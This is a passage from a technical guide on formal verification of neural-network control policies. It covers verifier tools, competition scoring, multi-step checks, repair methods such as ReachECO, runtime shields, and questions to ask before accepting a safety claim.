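1. Freeze the weights and everything else that affects the action, such as limits on the output, the precision of the arithmetic and any random choices. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, had to replace the activation functions in one network and remove the randomness from two others before their verifier could handle them. Their results therefore apply to the modified versions.
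2. Write out the property again for every input that matters. If the training check held an input at its observed value, give that input its full range.
3. Search for a counterexample first, because the search is fast and one success settles the question. If it finds none, compute bounds over the whole of X, then split the regions where those bounds are too loose. Li and colleagues recommend this order for α,β-CROWN, which also repeats the search inside the smaller regions.
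4. When the time limit expires, record the proved, refuted and undecided regions separately, with their sizes.
5. Run each counterexample through the real policy to confirm it, then decide what to do about every region without a proof.

Which input the verifier splits in step 3 can greatly affect how long verification takes. The simplest rule is to halve the widest input interval. α,β-CROWN can also multiply each interval's width by the input's slope in its linear bounds and halve the interval with the largest product. Suppose a queue length has a slope of 3 and an interval of width 0.2, while a growth rate has a slope of 0.5 and an interval of width 0.8. The products are 0.6 and 0.4, so the verifier splits the queue length, although its interval is narrower.

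The separate records in step 4 prevent a common misreading. If a check of 1,000 equal pieces of X proves 940, refutes 10 and leaves 50 undecided, the policy breaks the rule on at most 6 per cent of X. The true share could be far smaller, because one bad input is enough to refute a piece and the undecided pieces may contain no bad inputs.

Engineers can use the tools mentioned earlier to map the region where the network fails. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the map to collect more training data, design a safeguard or estimate the remaining risk. For a simulated lunar lander, one approximate tool mapped 75 per cent of that region in 85 seconds without including any safe states. A statistical tool mapped slightly more in 12 seconds, with an error of 0.5 per cent.

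### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Marzari and colleagues classify the verifiers Marabou and NeuralSAT as complete, meaning they would prove or disprove every property given enough time. They count α,β-CROWN as complete only when it splits exhaustively or is combined with an exact solver. In their comparison on reinforcement-learning policies, tools based on bounds handled large numbers of queries better than exact solvers did. They recommend exact solvers mainly for finding concrete counterexamples.

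By default, α,β-CROWN stops refining its bounds after 360 seconds, which is sensible for everyday use but short for a final check.

An annual competition compares the available tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools, followed by Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

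A tool can take part in the competition without being sound. SobolBox, which came twelfth, estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as true if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. A safety claim should therefore name the verifier and explain what a result of "true" from that verifier means.

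Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs, because anyone can run the network on the input and check the output. The organisers do this when two tools disagree. Earlier rules allowed counterexamples a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within X. If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Engineers can avoid most such disputes by verifying a slightly stricter property than they need.

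Some policies are hard to verify with any current tool. Many policies have memory, which Marzari and colleagues consider a central open problem. Such a policy's actions depend on hidden values that build up from past observations. If the verifier allows these values to vary freely within a range, it includes combinations that no real history could produce, and may find failures that can never occur. Transformers are hard to verify for similar reasons, since their actions depend on long histories, and their attention layers do not fit methods designed for ReLUs. For teams of agents, researchers do not yet know when checking each agent separately is enough to show that the whole team is safe.

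### Safe steps and safe runs

Most tools check one decision at a time. Suppose the rule is "brake fully when an obstacle is within 10 metres", and the car can slow down by 5 m/s every second. At 20 m/s, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so if it starts braking at 10 metres, it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 10) ≈ 17 m/s. Every decision obeyed the rule, but the car was already going too fast when the rule began to apply.

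Engineers can search for a run of k steps that breaks a requirement by joining k copies of the network and constraining how the environment may respond between steps. Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL, a tool that does this, and applied it to three learned systems: Aurora, a congestion controller; Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster.

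| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | does not keep the same rate forever on an excellent connection | no counterexample up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | eventually speeds up on an excellent connection | refuted with 2 steps |
| Aurora | slows down at once under heavy packet loss | refuted with 1 step |
| Aurora | eventually slows down under heavy packet loss | no counterexample up to 8 steps |
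| Pensieve | does not stream a whole short video at the lowest quality on a fast connection | refuted for every length from 2 to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | does not keep choosing higher quality on a very slow connection | no counterexample from 2 to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | starts no job when all resources are in use | refuted with 1 step |

In the second case, Aurora kept reducing its sending rate on an excellent connection until it reached the minimum and stayed there. Amir and colleagues, however, proved that the Aurora network they checked does eventually speed up, so a result for one trained network and one exact wording of a property may not hold for a different network or wording.

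If a search finds no counterexample within 8 steps, a longer run could still contain one, and search time grows quickly as steps are added. For Aurora's fourth requirement, whiRL took seconds for up to 3 steps, minutes for 4 to 6, and hours for 7 or 8. At 9 steps it reached its 24-hour limit. As with Trainify, a counterexample may also be false. In whiRL, this happens when the constraints are too permissive.

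Proofs without a step limit usually rely on a set of safe states that the system cannot leave, like the set φ in REVEL.

For neural controllers, Li and colleagues define the set with a function V, often another neural network, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The set contains all states in a box B where V is below a threshold ρ. The verifier then has to prove, for every state x in B with next state x′, that

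either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ lies in B,

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The first option excludes states outside the set, and the second keeps the system inside it. With κ = 0.1, V falls to at most 35 per cent of its starting value after ten steps, so the system also approaches its target.

All these proofs depend on a model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues also point out that many-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which makes claims about it hard to compare.

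### Training first and verifying later

Some engineers run the verifier only after training. This is simpler because any training algorithm works, the task reward stays the same, and nobody has to choose a verifier weight. The verifier can also be as slow and exact as necessary, and engineers can replace it with a better one without retraining the policy.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, used this approach for a pendulum with a motor only just strong enough to hold it horizontally. They wanted the largest set of angles and speeds that the pendulum would never leave, despite disturbances of up to a tenth of the motor's strength. They also had to prove a limit on how strongly the disturbances could affect the pendulum's motion.

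During training, the researchers used gradients instead of a verifier to search for states that violated these conditions, and penalised the violations. They then froze the controller and ran α,β-CROWN on sets of different sizes, each time halving the gap between the largest set it had proved and the smallest it had failed to prove. Sizes below are areas on a plot of angle against speed.

| Controller and check | Certified area |
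|---|---|
| Initial controller, older method | 0.16 |
| Initial controller, α,β-CROWN | 8.2 |
| Trained controller, α,β-CROWN | 12.5 |

Switching to the tighter verifier increased the certified area by a factor of about 51 without any change to the controller. Training then increased it by another 52 per cent. Training took 6 minutes and the final verification took 26, so running the full check after every update would have been impractical.

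For the trained controller, the gradient search found no violation up to an area of 13.1. The verifier could not prove the remaining 0.6, so that part is undecided. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to looser bounds on the more complex trained functions. They also excluded a tiny region around the target, where the verifier's strict inequalities cannot hold. They trained the controller directly on the safety conditions, using known equations of motion, so their result does not show how well a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a task reward would do in such a check.

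The main risk of verifying only after training is that no trained policy passes. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles. The five best reached it in 91 to 97 per cent of trials and had no collisions in 100 random trials. The verifier found counterexamples for all five, and none of the hundreds of agents the researchers analysed was safe on every input.

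Verifier feedback during training can also shorten the final check. Li and colleagues report that, on a two-dimensional drone task, a model trained on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. It is therefore reasonable to try ordinary training first and add verifier feedback if the final check fails or takes too long.

### What to do with regions that have no proof

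An undecided region may only need more time, finer splitting or a different verifier. If it stays undecided, engineers should treat it as unsafe.

Training longer on the same reward may not fix a region with confirmed failures. Eliyahu and colleagues verified Aurora after each of seven training episodes. The two requirements for which they found no counterexample in the final network already passed after the first episode, while the other two failed every time. Engineers probably need to change the reward or the training data and then repeat the whole check, because new weights can introduce failures in regions that had a proof.

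A repair changes the policy only where it fails. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes ReachECO, a repair method for controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. ReachECO follows all possible states forward in time until some of them might become unsafe, then looks for a different action at that point. If none helps, as with the car that is already going too fast to brake, it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence that is one step longer. Since a cell can have only one action, a solver then combines the changes and resolves any conflicts.

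In a cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair all five trained controllers and prove that they would never hit the car in front. When given the states that make a crash unavoidable, ReachECO changed the action in about 8 per cent of the cells. Retraining the same controllers on their failures also led to safety proofs, but changed about 97 per cent of the cells. ReachECO still succeeded when it was not given the unavoidable-crash states. Retraining neural networks with a different method for another 200,000 steps produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

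Another controller, for a simulated car, showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The original controller may have had a rare fault, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose, but the repair made it unnecessary to find out which. The method needs a model of the system, and the experiments involved only a few state variables.

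Engineers can also restrict the policy to the region covered by the proof. The system then has to detect when it is about to leave that region and switch to a fallback controller. A learned congestion controller could fall back on Cubic, for example, but engineers would need separate evidence that Cubic is safe in the states where it takes over.

A shield offers more protection. It checks the policy's actions while the system is running and replaces any that would break a rule, as REVEL does during training. In the two-dimensional world, the shield that Corsi and colleagues used prevented all collisions. It replaced only 5 to 11 per cent of actions, but checking every action made each run take 31 to 40 times as much computing time.

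They therefore used verification to find where the shield was unnecessary. A fast sampling method first divided the inputs into regions that seemed safe and regions with known failures. Marabou then checked the seemingly safe regions, and any with a counterexample moved to the unsafe group. This took about 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy. The unsafe group contained around 60,000 small regions, so the researchers merged neighbouring ones to speed up lookups. Merging adds some safe states to the group, which adds computing time but does not weaken the guarantee.

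When the shield was active only in the unsafe group, it ran at 29 to 45 per cent of steps, and computing time fell to 13 to 22 times that of the policy alone. On a second task, in which a robot navigates without a map, computing time fell from between 4.4 and 4.8 times that of the policy alone to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification for this task, so those policies have only a statistical guarantee. The shield also requires a correct description of how the system moves, and the safe action it chooses may not be the best one for the task.

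### What to ask before accepting a safety claim

A reader who sees "trained with formal verification" used as a safety claim should ask for:

- a certificate for the exact network in use, from a check that ran after the last change to the weights or the surrounding code;
- the full property, with the range of every input and a list of any inputs that the check held fixed;
- the proved, refuted and undecided shares of X, instead of an average score;
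- the name of the verifier, whether it is sound, and how long it ran;
- a statement of whether the proof covers single decisions or whole runs, and for runs, their length and the model of the environment;
- an explanation of what the system does in states without a proof, with evidence that this is safe.
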